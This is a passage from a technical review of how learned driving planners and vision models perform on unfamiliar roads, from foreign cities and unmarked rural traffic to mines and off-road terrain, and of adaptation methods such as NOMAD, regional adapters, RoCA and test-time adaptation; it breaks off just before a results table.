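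Even the best planners often stayed in a lane that the road works had closed. PDM-Closed left the permitted lanes in 27% of scenes, but in only 9% when closed lanes were also counted as drivable. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that centrelines help PDM-Closed and PLUTO in ordinary traffic but make it harder for them to leave a lane when they have to. A mapped centreline on a gravel road could cause the same problem wherever a new pothole or a parked lorry made it out of date.

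### Between nuPlan and Waymo data

Reinforcement-learning policies also perform worse when tested on a different collection of recorded traffic from the one they were trained on. In *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) trained policies on 5,000 scenarios from either the Waymo Open Motion Dataset or the Boston part of nuPlan. They tested each policy in closed loop on 1,000 scenarios from both collections, with simulated traffic that responded to the car. Each policy received ten waypoints along its route and a simulated laser scan of nearby obstacles and road edges.

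The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the car reached its destination, for five training algorithms.

| Algorithm | Waymo test, trained on Waymo | Waymo test, trained on nuPlan | nuPlan test, trained on nuPlan | nuPlan test, trained on Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 88 | 76 | 79 | 79 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81 | 75 | 72 | 65 |
| TRPO-PID | 67 | 42 | 52 | 56 |
| OnCRPO | 82 | 90 | 92 | 75 |
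| P3O | 89 | 74 | 78 | 75 |
| Average | 81 | 71 | 75 | 70 |

On average, training on the other collection lowered scores by 10 points on the Waymo test and 5 on the nuPlan test. Keswani and Bhattacharyya also trained versions with an extra network that predicts how soon the car will collide or leave the road, and found a similar difference. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of their Waymo scenarios, which contain more vehicles (85 on average, against 52), longer routes and more junctions.

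The pattern depends on the algorithm, though. With OnCRPO, the policy trained in Boston reached its destination more often on the Waymo test than the policy trained on Waymo data. It also drove less safely. Its penalty for collisions and leaving the road was 7.6 per scenario, against 2.6 for the Waymo-trained policy. The average asymmetry therefore only weakly supports the idea that variety helps.

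All these results are zero-shot. Further training for the new city may improve a policy, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found for policies moved from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh.

### Planners that use cameras

The planners in *Shift & Drift* and *Dash2Sim* receive a ready-made description of the scene. A planner that works from camera images has to interpret an unfamiliar place as well as plan, and it may have memorised the places it was trained on.

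Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 90% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a popular benchmark built from nuPlan recordings, are within 4 metres of a training scene. They redivided the data so that training and test streets did not overlap, then tested planners trained on the old and new divisions on the same 7,941 scenes. Three camera-based planners scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, when they had not trained on the test locations. A planner with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

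The planner that lost most dropped 6.9 points where a training drive had passed the same spot in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. Much of what it had learned from the original training data was therefore specific to particular streets. When the researchers left Pittsburgh out of the training data, two of the planners lost about 11 points there and less than one point in the other cities. NAVSIM scores each plan on a recorded scene rather than in a full closed-loop test, so it does not show whether the errors would accumulate.

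Two further tests are open-loop. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained SparseDrive, a camera-based planner, on the Boston part of nuScenes. The planner's average path error was 0.61 metres in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. The cameras were arranged the same way in both cities, so the likely causes are the different streets and driving on the left.

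The loss was much larger when the cameras changed too. In *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026) tested three planners on 2.6 hours of recordings from Germany, made with a similar but not identical set of cameras. None of the planners had trained on these recordings.

| Planner | Path error, nuScenes | Path error, Germany | Collisions, nuScenes | Collisions, Germany |
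|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive-S | 0.61 m | 4.22 m | 0.08% | 2.73% |
| Abouelazm and colleagues' planner | 0.71 m | 2.31 m | 0.07% | 0.68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | not given | 1.48 m | not given | 0.87% |

SparseDrive's plans were already 2.4 metres off after one second. An unfamiliar road alone seems unlikely to cause such a large error so soon. The new cameras may have led the planner to misestimate distances or the car's speed. Abouelazm and colleagues built their planner on SparseDrive's image-processing network but changed how it chooses a path. It scores many paths the car could physically follow, and its training penalises those that collide or leave the road. This planner's error in Germany was little more than half SparseDrive's, so the way a planner chooses its path also affects how well it transfers.

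In one German scene, the road bends left shortly before a right turn. SparseDrive was instructed to turn right and planned a path straight into the lane divider, while the new planner followed the bend. Alpamayo, a large vision-language model for driving, had the smallest path error. It was trained on much broader data and is more than 100 times the size of the other two, so the test cannot separate the effects of data variety and model size.

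### New towns in CARLA

CARLA's simulated towns allow closed-loop tests in which the cameras and weather stay the same and only the roads change. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained reinforcement-learning agents to steer from a single front camera in two towns and tested them in two others, with no other traffic. A plain agent finished 5% of its drives in Town03 and 33% in Town04. Varying the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images raised these rates to 30% and 80%. The best agent reached 37% and 86%; it trained on unvaried images but learned to predict the content of future images and to ignore cues about which town it was in.

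The averages combine very different results from individual routes. In Town03, the agent trained with varied images finished 98% of its drives on one route and 74% on another, but none on the remaining four. The agents received no directions, so they could not know which exit the test required at a junction. Some of these failures may therefore be wrong turns by an agent that could otherwise drive the road. Khanzada and Kwon give no scores for the training towns, so their results show which agent transfers best but not how much any agent's performance fell in unfamiliar towns.

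Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz*, tested a vision-language-action agent in traffic, giving it spoken-style directions such as "turn left". They used only drives in Town05 to train a small network that turns the large model's description of the scene into a path. The large model had already been trained on all the towns, so the other towns were new only to the small network.

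| Town | Share of route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Town05, used in training | 94% | 33 |
| Town01 | 84% | 23 |
| Town02 | 94% | 28 |
| Town03, routes of several kilometres | 85% | 3 |

The agent could navigate unfamiliar roads, but even in a familiar town it had 11 vehicle collisions per kilometre. On the long routes in Town03, collisions and red-light violations reduced its driving score to almost zero. An older agent scored 6 there, largely because it stood still, and completed only 13% of the distance.

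## Tests in traffic and terrain without lanes

CARLA's towns, nuPlan's cities and the drone sites in *Shift & Drift* all have lanes that a planner can follow. Researchers have also tested models where road users ignore the lanes or where there are none, but few of these tests involve driving a vehicle. In most, the model has to recognise, predict or describe what it sees.

### Motorcycle traffic in India

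For *MotoVerse*, Paturkar, Gangisetty and Jawahar (2026) recorded 16 riders for more than 50 hours on urban and suburban roads in India, using one forward-facing camera on a motorcycle. They cut the video into 949 clips, each showing one manoeuvre by the rider, and tracked over 31,000 surrounding road users, about half of them on motorised two-wheelers. The 270 test clips come from four riders who do not appear in the training data.

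The benchmark has two tasks. In the first, a model receives the opening part of a clip and classifies the rider's manoeuvre as one of seven options, such as a left turn, a lane change or a stop. In the second, it receives half a second of another road user's positions in the image and predicts the next second and a half. The table compares models trained on MotoVerse with untuned vision-language models. The simple guess is always "left turn" in the first task and, in the second, that each road user stays where it last appeared in the image.

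| Model | Trained on MotoVerse | Correct manoeuvre, half the clip seen | Average path error, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple guess | | 31% | 94 |
| I3D, a video network | Yes | 53% | |
| SGNet, a path predictor | Yes | | 52 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, general-purpose | No | 34% | 70 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B, driving | No | 41% | 86 |
| UniDriveVLA, driving | No | 34% | 95 |
| DriveLMM-o1, driving | No | 23% | 89 |
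| Alpamayo 1.5, driving | No | 10% | no usable answer |

Most models without fine-tuning scored close to the simple guesses, including those trained on driving data. Cosmos-Reason2 reached 60% when it saw whole clips, slightly more than the best video network, but the whole clips ran until the manoeuvre was over.

On MotoVerse, Alpamayo output "U-turn" for most clips, and when prompted for positions it produced a prose description of the scene. In the German test by Abouelazm and colleagues, the same model had the smallest path error of three planners. Its failure on MotoVerse therefore probably resulted more from the unfamiliar question format than from Indian traffic.

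Annotators marked 457 of the clips as having "weak traffic structure", meaning road users, including the rider, often leave the lanes. The label describes behaviour, so the road may be paved and clearly painted. After seeing half of each clip, the four trained video networks scored 1.7 to 5.4 points lower on these clips than on the whole test set.

Comparing the weak-structure clips with the whole test set understates the loss, because the whole set includes those clips. The published percentages imply that 128 of the 270 test clips are labeled weak-structure. Compared with the other 142, the loss is between 3 and 10 points. All four networks did worse on the weak-structure clips, but they were all tested on the same clips, and with so few of them even a 10-point gap could be due to chance.

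In path prediction, by contrast, every model had a smaller error on the weak-structure clips, including the static guess, which predicts no movement. Errors in this table are relative to the size of the road user in the image, and the last two columns divide each error by the static guess's error.

| Predictor | Error, all clips | Error, weak structure | Share of static error, all clips | Share of static error, weak structure |
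|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static guess | 0.705 | 0.672 | 100% | 100% |
| SGNet | 0.389 | 0.372 | 55% | 55% |
| BiTraP | 0.423 | 0.401 | 60% | 60% |
| ABC+ | 0.474 | 0.463 | 67% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untuned | 0.523 | 0.496 | 74% | 74% |
| UniDriveVLA, untuned | 0.693 | 0.657 | 98% | 98% |

The error of the static guess is the distance that road users moved across the image, relative to their size. They moved less in the weak-structure clips, perhaps because crowded traffic is slow, and this made every model's task easier. Paturkar and colleagues give the same explanation for the lower errors. Weak structure makes almost no difference once that effect is removed. SGNet's error is 45% lower than that of the static guess whether or not road users keep to their lanes.

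This is evidence that traffic without lane discipline is not inherently unpredictable, at least over a second and a half. A vehicle's present motion largely determines where it will go in such a short time, as Bahari and colleagues also suggested.

The result does not show that models that depend on lanes, such as the predictor in *Stay on Track*, would do well in this traffic. None of the MotoVerse predictors received a lane map, and SGNet had trained on this kind of traffic. If a lane-based predictor did badly here, it would be because it relies on lanes, and a model trained without them might have no special difficulty.

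Camera movement, which is a bigger problem for motorcycles than for cars, had a clearer effect. In clips where the rider leaned sharply or the road shook the camera, the static error rose to 0.763 and every predictor did worse.

Training on local data changed the manoeuvre scores far more than any difference between types of clip. Paturkar and colleagues adapted UniDriveVLA with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, here 0.3% of the total. With half the clip seen, the model's accuracy rose from 33.7% to 76.3%. Qwen3-VL-2B, which has the same architecture but no driving training, improved from 30.0% to 67.8%. Earlier training on driving therefore added about 4 points before adaptation and 9 points after.

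Adaptation helped less with early warning. Given only the first fifth of a clip, the adapted UniDriveVLA scored 50.4%, about the same as the best of the much smaller video networks. Its path error fell from 95 to 60 pixels but was still higher than SGNet's.

Some of the improvement probably came from learning the task itself, because several untuned models had given the same one or two answers to almost every clip. Without matching clips of traffic that keeps to lanes, nobody can tell how much of the original failure was due to domain shift.

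Five people from outside the project averaged 79% on 50 clips after seeing half of each clip. Each manoeuvre appeared equally often in those clips, unlike in the full test set, so this figure is not directly comparable with UniDriveVLA's 76.3%.

### Rural roads around Hyderabad

*METEOR* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2021), an older dataset, includes roads with no painted markings. It contains 1,250 one-minute dashcam clips from in and around Hyderabad, including several outlying areas chosen for their rural and unstructured roads. The labels record whether a road has lane markings, as well as behaviour such as driving on the wrong side and weaving through traffic.

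Five vehicle detectors trained on METEOR all scored lower on it than in published results on Waymo's American recordings. Swin-T did best on METEOR, with a mean average precision of 33 out of 100, compared with 37 on Waymo. The other four scored between 8 and 16 on METEOR and between 57 and 65 on Waymo.

The detectors had trained on METEOR, so these gaps do not measure transfer. Detection is also harder on METEOR, which has 16 categories of road user to Waymo's 4. Chandra and colleagues note that seven or eight of the 16 are missing from COCO, the dataset the detectors first trained on.

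A comparison within METEOR is more useful, because the categories stay the same:

| Detector | Urban, by day, dry | Rural | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 27 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Deformable DETR | 38 | 26 | 21 | 21 |
| YOLOv3 | 30 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| CenterNet | 33 | 14 | 16 | 14 |

Rural roads lowered the scores about as much as darkness or rain did. Missing lane markings are unlikely to be the direct cause, because a detector does not need them to draw a box around a lorry. Rural clips also differ in their backgrounds and mix of road users, and the training data may include fewer of them. The figures need some caution because the overall METEOR scores for DETR, Deformable DETR and CenterNet are each lower than any of that detector's scores in the table. This is hard to explain if all the tests used the same setup.

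### Questions about road scenes

Vision-language models can answer questions about photographs, so researchers can test them cheaply on roads where no self-driving car operates. But to drive a vehicle, a model must produce a path accurate to a few tens of centimetres, several times a second, and none of the benchmarks below tests this ability.

*GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tests models on 5,053 multiple-choice questions about scenes from six countries, without identifying the country. Perception questions cover what is in the scene, prediction questions what will happen next, and planning questions what the driver should do. Region questions require the model to work out the country and apply one of its traffic rules. The table shows the average accuracy of seven open models, in per cent.

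| | India | United States | China | United Kingdom | Japan | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 82 | 85 | 59 | 58 | 22 | 65 |
| Prediction | 70 | 62 | 58 | 56 | 42 | 62 |
| Planning | 71 | 73 | 67 | 71 | 81 | 75 |
| Region | 42 | 48 | 39 | 37 | 31 | 29 |

India comes first or second on three of the four tasks. Its images are from IDD, the collection on which the Cityscapes network lost more than half its labelling score in 2018, yet these models performed better on them than on scenes from Britain or Japan.

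The explanation is mostly that the questions test different things in each country. Those on Japan are mainly about road signs, and the models often failed to recognise the country's stop sign, an inverted triangle. Giving one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the relevant rule raised its score on Japanese perception from 16% to 82%. Questions on India are mostly about pedestrians and overtaking. A benchmark built on formal rules also has little to test on a village road with no signs.

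Models could answer many of the questions without the images. InternVL3-8B scored 61% with them and 49% without. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to cautious answers, such as slowing down or giving way, which are often right whatever the scene contains. They also acknowledge that multiple-choice answers do not measure how a model would plan a path.

Ma and colleagues then trained InternVL3-8B to answer as it would if given the local rule, which raised its overall score from 61% to 77%. The training covered the same six countries, so it is unclear whether the model would also improve in others.

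The results from Bangladesh look much worse. For *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) selected 500 images of mixed traffic, with rickshaws, roadside markets, flooded roads and buses that block the view. They tested three open models on identifying the main hazard, classifying it as immediate or likely to develop only later, rating its severity and choosing what the driver should do. A useful comparison is the score from always giving the most common answer.

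| Question | Best model | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a hazard? | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| What kind of hazard? | 38.2% | 41.0% |
| Immediate or later? | 12.4% | 80.8% |

None of the models did meaningfully better on any of these questions than giving the same answer every time. The model that was best at naming the hazard chose rickshaws for 85% of the images. The annotators thought most dangers might develop later, but MiniCPM-V-4.6 marked every image as an immediate risk, a mistake that would make a car too cautious. More worryingly, InternVL3-8B recognised none of the 58 hazards that the annotators rated as highly severe.

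A single photograph does not show how fast anything is moving, which makes timing and severity hard to judge. One person labelled each image before a review, so the study has no measure of how often people would agree on the labels. Al Maruf and colleagues also did not test images from any other country, so the same models might do just as badly on similar questions about Germany.

The annotators judged that 57% of the scenes might lead a model to assume Western road features that were not there, such as lane boundaries or zebra crossings. The prompt warned the models against this and asked them to flag such scenes, but the best model flagged fewer than 2% of them. This shows that the models were poor at recognizing the risk, but Al Maruf and colleagues did not check how often the models assumed a lane that was not there.

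Iyer, Rathinagiriswaran and Jyothikamalesh (2026) collected about 9,000 images in southern India for *RoadscapesQA*, from highways to village roads. Four models, none trained on the images, answered questions about the number of vehicles, their colours and the density of traffic. The best, Phi-3.5, got 67% of the counting questions right, and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 60%.

Iyer and colleagues scored the models' descriptions by how close they were in meaning to the correct answer, with identical answers scoring 1. GPT-4o scored 0.70 for general surroundings, and the best score for individual objects was 0.50. These models date from 2024, and the results do not separate village roads from highways. The descriptions also include details, such as the colour of a lorry, that have little bearing on whether a car can get past it.

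### A simulated mine

Zeng and colleagues built UnsDrive, a planner for the unmarked roads of open-pit mines, and a simulator called MineLoop to test it. MineLoop reconstructs mine terrain from surveys and drone mapping, then adds trucks, excavators and loaders that respond to the vehicle being tested. It can also simulate dust, fog and darkness.

Slopes and stockpiles hide much of the ground in a mine, and a planner that has detected no obstacle behind one may treat the space there as free. UnsDrive represents "unknown space" separately. It divides its surroundings into small cubes and checks how many of the last N laser scans observed each one. A scan observes a cube if a beam either stops in it or passes through it. The cube's visibility is

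V = n / N

where n is the number of scans that observed it. The planner assigns a probability of 1 − V to "unknown" and multiplies the network's probabilities for everything else, such as rock or free ground, by V. It then calculates the risk r of each point on a possible path:

r = P_obstacle + α × P_unknown

The constant α lies between 0 and 1, so unknown ground counts as risky, but less risky than a visible obstacle. Suppose a cube was visible in two of five scans, and the network estimates a 10% chance that it contains an obstacle. Then V is 0.4, P_obstacle is 0.04 and P_unknown is 0.6. With α set at 0.5, the risk is 0.34, whereas a planner that ignored visibility would put it at 0.10.

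Training penalizes UnsDrive for planned paths that include points with a risk above a set tolerance. When driving, it generates several paths and lowers the score of any that cross obstacles or unknown ground.

Zeng and colleagues compared UnsDrive with four designs from urban driving research. The first two measures come from open-loop tests on simulated recordings. The success rate is the share of closed-loop test drives that reached their destination.

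| Planner | Average path error | Collision rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OccNet | 2.59 m | 1.51% | 43.69% |
| OccWorld | 1.74 m | 1.29% | 47.26% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 m | 0.36% | 53.14% |
| SparseWorld | 0.85 m | 0.33% | 58.27% |
| UnsDrive | 0.44 m | 0.10% | 68.56% |

Most of UnsDrive's lead comes from the way it handles unknown space. Without its representation of unknown space, its training penalty or its risk-based choice of path, its success rate was 55%, in the same range as the better urban designs. Adding the representation alone raised the rate to 64%, and the other two parts together added another 5 points. The full planner still failed to reach its destination in almost a third of drives.

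Zeng and colleagues interpret the urban designs' results as evidence of a large domain gap between city streets and mines. That would follow if those planners had been trained on street data without any mine data. However, the paper calls them "adapted" baselines and gives training details only for UnsDrive, so it is unclear whether they were trained on mine data.

The scores suggest that the urban designs were trained on mine data. SparseWorld's average error in the mine was 0.85 metres, while SparseDrive, another urban design, had an error of 4.22 metres when Abouelazm and colleagues moved it from nuScenes to German roads without retraining. A planner that had not been trained on mine data would be unlikely to have an error in a mine about a fifth the size of SparseDrive's on another country's streets. If the urban designs did train on mine data, the study shows which design suits a mine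 best but does not measure transfer.

All of these results come from simulation, and UnsDrive was trained and tested in the same simulator. Driverless trucks already operate in some real mines, but UnsDrive has not driven one.

### Real vehicles off the road

Researchers in off-road driving build systems that do not rely on lanes. The systems' main task is to estimate *traversability*, meaning whether a vehicle can safely cross a given piece of ground.

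Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, trained a network to estimate traversability from satellite images, aerial laser scans and public maps. The network learned from 1,130 kilometres of drivers' GPS traces, about two-thirds of which lay more than five metres from the centre of any mapped road or trail.

A GPS trace shows that a vehicle crossed a piece of ground, but ground without a trace may also be passable. The training method therefore treats untraced ground as undetermined and uses slope, sudden changes in height and the strength of laser reflections to estimate whether a vehicle could cross it.

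Viswanath and colleagues tested the network on a Warthog, an all-terrain robot, at two sites in Texas that were absent from the training data. A second planner on the robot avoided nearby obstacles using live sensor data. On four routes, the researchers ran this local planner both with and without the learned long-range route:

| | Local planner alone | With the learned route |
|---|---|---|
| Operator interventions | 14 | 2 |
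| Average distance between interventions | 135 m | 876 m |
| Extra distance compared with a human operator | 13.9% | 5.5% |

On one route, the local planner could not detect the flat ground beyond an embankment, so the robot climbed the slope and came dangerously close to a lake. The learned route went around. In other places the network was too cautious, especially where grass changed to brush, and it sometimes avoided lightly wooded ground that a person would have driven through. On a longer route, the robot came to a heap of sand that was not on its map, stopped and found another way to the goal.

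This is a zero-shot success on real ground with no lanes. However, both the training data and the test sites were off-road, so the result shows transfer from one off-road area to another. It does not show how a system trained on city streets would perform there. The robot also travelled at no more than 2 metres per second (about 7 km/h), which left plenty of time to stop.

Off-road systems also struggle with things missing from their training data. In the field trials described in *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025), a learned method called WayFASTER classified a log as traversable and drove into rocks covered by leaves. A method that used only the shape of the terrain treated grass and bushes as solid and found no way past the log. The paper's new method got past it in two of three attempts. In the third, a wheel struck the trunk and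 the robot lost track of its position.

Most of the vehicles in this research are much smaller than a car. *VLA-R* (2025) trained a vision-language-action policy for a small wheeled robot, the Jackal, on about two hours of manual driving among trees, rocks and stumps. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that drives itself over rough ground at 6 to 10 metres per second (22 to 36 km/h). Its builders found that reliability also depended on cooling the computer, compensating for delays and being able to make repairs. Training a model only on recorded images does not address any of these.

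Mallak, Aasi and colleagues (2026) used a full-size car in *See Less, Drive Better*. They trained an end-to-end system in simulation, using image features from a general vision-language model. At each moment they hid a random selection of those features so that the policy could not learn to rely on any one part of the image. This improved performance by an average of 6.2% over the previous best method in simulated tests with unfamiliar seasons, weather and light.

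Mallak and colleagues then ran the policy in the real car, without further training, on a rural road in a public park and in a parking garage. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to testing a learned driver on an unfamiliar kind of road. But they describe the drives and don't score them, so there is no failure rate to compare with the car's performance on a marked street.

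## Trials of remedies

In most of the tests so far, a planner drove in the new place exactly as it had learned to drive in the old one. Engineers can also adapt the planner to the new place. Some of the methods they have tried need a detailed map, some need recordings from local roads, and others need only what the car observes as it drives. Another strategy, used by the British company Wayve, is to train the planner on driving so varied that few places are new to it.

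The clearest measure of a remedy is the share of the loss that it recovers:

recovery = (error before − error after) / (error before − error at home)

If a planner's path error is 0.6 metres on roads like those it was trained on, 1.0 metre on unfamiliar roads, and 0.8 metres on the unfamiliar roads after adaptation, the remedy has recovered half of the lost accuracy. Without a comparable error from familiar roads, researchers can measure how far the error fell but not what share of the lost accuracy was recovered.

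### A map but no recorded driving

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* presents NOMAD, a method that adapts a driving policy using the new city's lane-level map, its speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density. Nobody has to record any driving there. The method has three steps:

1. A policy learns by imitation in the old city.
2. Software takes pieces of the new city's map, places cars on the lanes and gives each one a goal.
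3. Every car runs a copy of the same policy, which improves by trial and error. This is known as *self-play*. A car earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.

CaRL, the reinforcement-learning planner that did best in *Shift & Drift*, also learned from its own mistakes, but its training did not include maps of the test sites.

With such a plain reward, a policy could learn to reach its goals in ways that no human would drive. The training therefore includes a penalty for departing from the old policy, which had learned from human driving. The penalty is proportional to

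D = Σ π₀(a) ln[π₀(a) / π(a)]

averaged over the drive. The sum runs over the possible actions a, π₀(a) is the probability that the old policy gives to an action, and π(a) is the new policy's probability. Suppose the old policy chose equally often between two actions. If the new one chooses them 90% and 10% of the time, D is 0.51. At 99% and 1%, it is 1.61. The penalty rises steeply as the new policy abandons something that the old one often did, and it is zero where the two agree.

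The main test moved a policy from Boston to Singapore, using 800 nine-second nuPlan scenarios. The policy controlled all the moving vehicles in closed loop. Success meant reaching the goal in time, and the realism score compared the vehicles' movements with those of recorded human drivers.

| Policy | Success in Singapore | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 19% | 0.61 |
| Imitation in Boston, no adaptation | 42% | 0.68 |
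| Imitation of 3,200 Singapore scenarios | 55% | 0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |
| Recorded human driving, in the policy's set of movements | 88% | 0.81 |

Some versions of NOMAD reached more goals than the replayed human recordings, but this does not show that they drive better than people. To replay the recordings, the researchers rounded each human movement to one that the policy could make, which probably caused some of the replays to miss their goals.

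In a typical NOMAD run adapting a policy from Boston to Singapore, the failure rate fell from 57.7% to 7.7%. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. A car left the road in 36.0% of scenarios before adaptation and in 0.9% afterwards, while collisions fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. From Singapore to Boston, the failure rate fell from 63.3% to 13.6%. The method corrects habits such as driving on the wrong side of the road. In one Boston scenario, the unadapted policy kept to the left, as in Singapore, and two of its cars collided head-on within four seconds.

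Much of this gain came from using the new city's map. When the researchers ran self-play on Boston streets instead, success in Singapore rose much less. Adding 3,200 recorded Singapore scenarios to the training gave results only modestly better than NOMAD's. Cars trained by self-play without the Boston policy also reached nearly every goal, but their speeds and accelerations were less like those of human drivers.

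NOMAD depends on lane-level maps, which seriously limits its use on unstructured roads. Even in the nuPlan cities, gaps in the map left kerbside parking and access areas under-represented in training, and a village road may have no such map. The reward uses only road edges, collisions and goals, so engineers might be able to build a simulator from surveyed edges alone. The published version, however, places its cars on lanes.

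Every vehicle in NOMAD's simulated traffic is a copy of the same policy with the same reward, so self-play alone would not produce a motorcycle that squeezes past on the shoulder or a cow that stands in the road. NOMAD also leaves out perception, so it cannot stop a camera network from misclassifying a ditch as road.

### Adapters for particular regions

A company that operates in several regions might keep a slightly different planner for each. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, tested whether such a collection helps in a region that none of the planners covers. Their system adds one shared *adapter* and four regional ones, each a small set of weights, to a fixed network. The four regions are two university campuses, a suburb and a controlled test site. They tested the system in three other places, all in Aichi Prefecture, Japan: a research campus, a suburb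 and an open park.

The trial measured *lateral offset*, the farthest that a planned path strays sideways in eight seconds from a straight line along the starting lane. This is an odd measure of driving, because even a perfect path has a large offset on a bend, and a car that barely moves scores very well.

Choosing among the existing adapters hardly helped. The simplest rule, which always uses the adapter from the nearest region, gave an average offset of 13.7 metres, and none of eight more elaborate methods did better. Even a perfect choice for every scene would have reduced the offset by only 0.9 metres.

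Retraining helped more. Li and colleagues mixed 20 scenes from the new suburb with 200 from the original regions and trained all the adapters for about five minutes on one consumer graphics card. The training rewarded progress, comfort, safety and keeping to the route. Like NOMAD, it needed the map and the route but no recorded driving. On a separate set of scenes from the three places, the average offset fell from 12.4 to 6.9 metres.

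Including scenes from the original regions in the retraining kept the planner from getting much worse there. The offsets in the four original regions rose by a combined 0.9 metres with these scenes, and by a combined 17 to 38 metres when the researchers retrained without them or any other safeguard against forgetting.

The open park is the closest any of these trials came to an unstructured road. It lacks the opposing pairs of lanes found in all the training regions. The nearest region's adapter had an offset of 31.9 metres there, compared with less than 5 metres in each of the other two places. The researchers then retrained the shared adapter on distorted scenes from the original regions. They rotated lanes by up to 45 degrees, bent centrelines by up to 3 metres and deleted one lane boundary half the time.

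Varying the lanes in the planner's training data, combined with the best-matching regional adapter, cut the offset in the park to 11.1 metres without any data from the test sites, but the offset rose to nearly 8 metres in the other two places. The park result comes from only ten scenes with widely varying offsets. Still, it suggests that engineers can use this method to prepare a planner for unfamiliar layouts.

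Li and colleagues also retrained a planner on three nuPlan cities at a time and tested it in the fourth. In Singapore, retraining reduced the offset in open-loop tests by 35%, from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, but the planner drove worse in closed loop. Its score fell from 86 to 60 out of 100, and its score for staying within the drivable area fell from 97 to 76. The retrained planners drove worse than the original in all four cities, and the difference was statistically significant in three.

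The planner retrained on the 20 suburban scenes has no closed-loop results and has not driven a real vehicle. A related version drove a small electric vehicle on a course in one of its training regions. It completed one run, but in another it crept forward for 72 metres and stopped.

### Recordings from the new place

Camera-based planners also have to adjust to how a new city looks. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapted two such planners, SparseDrive and VAD, using recordings from the new city.

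RoCA adds a second predictor to an ordinary planner. The predictor stores 7,168 reference situations in 112 groups, with a recorded path for each situation. For a new scene, it selects a group, measures how similar the scene is to each situation in that group and combines their paths. This statistical method, a *Gaussian process*, also gives a variance, which is larger when the scene resembles none of the references.

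As a simplified example, suppose there is no noise and only one reference, whose path ends one metre to the left of the group's average path. Let k be the similarity between the new scene and the reference, from 0 to 1. The predicted path then ends k metres to the left of the average, with a variance of 1 − k². A similarity of 0.9 gives a prediction 0.9 metres to the left and a variance of 0.19, while a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.1 metres and a variance of 0.99.

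In an unfamiliar scene, RoCA falls back on an average path and outputs a high variance. That path may be a sensible guess at a new junction in Singapore, but on a gravel road, the average of many city drives could take the car through a pothole.

The researchers then trained the original planner to match these predictions, giving less weight to those with high variance. This stage can use images alone or images with the paths human drivers took. The table shows average path errors and collision rates for planners moved from Boston to Singapore.

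| Training method | SparseDrive error | SparseDrive collisions | VAD error | VAD collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training in Boston | 0.90 m | 0.17% | 1.25 m | 0.43% |
| RoCA, Boston data only | 0.79 m | 0.15% | 1.18 m | 0.21% |
| RoCA, Singapore images | 0.71 m | 0.13% | 1.03 m | 0.19% |
| Ordinary retraining, Singapore human paths | 0.54 m | 0.11% | 1.19 m | 0.26% |
| RoCA, Singapore human paths | 0.49 m | 0.10% | 0.95 m | 0.18% |

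Retraining SparseDrive on human paths from Singapore cut its error by 40% with ordinary retraining and by 46% with RoCA, while RoCA with images alone cut it by 21%. Ordinary retraining cut VAD's error by only 4%, less than RoCA achieved without any Singapore data. How much local recordings help thus depends heavily on the planner and on how engineers use them.

A small amount of data can be enough if the training method is good. Ordinary retraining on a random 5% of the Singapore training data barely changed SparseDrive's error (0.89 metres), while RoCA reduced it to 0.71. When Yasarla and colleagues instead selected the 5% with the highest variance, the most uncertain scenes, the error fell only a little further, to 0.67, so most of the benefit came from the training method.

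All these tests are open-loop, so they leave the same doubt as the lateral offsets in Singapore. But the image-only version has an advantage over NOMAD on unmapped roads, because its adaptation stage needs no lane map.

### What the car observes while driving

*Test-time adaptation* changes a network while it is in use. The method in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* uses two signals to adjust a few of a planner's parameters as each new set of images arrives. In SparseDrive, it adjusts 7,680 of 86 million parameters, which takes about 18 milliseconds.

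The first signal is the confidence of the planner's perception. If the network gives probability q that an object is, say, a car, the training loss is

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

The entropy loss for a yes-or-no prediction with probability q is 0.69 when q is 0.5, and 0.33 when q is 0.9 or 0.1. Reducing this loss pushes the network towards a definite answer, whether or not that answer is right. If a detector gave an unfamiliar handcart a 40% chance of being a road user, this loss alone would push that probability towards zero.

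The loss for the second signal is the squared distance between the car's present position and the position the planner predicted for it a moment ago. A change to the parameters takes effect only if it would have reduced this distance, and the parameters must stay close to a running average of their recent values. They return to their original values at the start of each new scene.

The table shows how much adaptation helped the Boston-trained SparseDrive in Singapore. In Boston, its path error was 0.61 metres and its collision rate was 0.01%.

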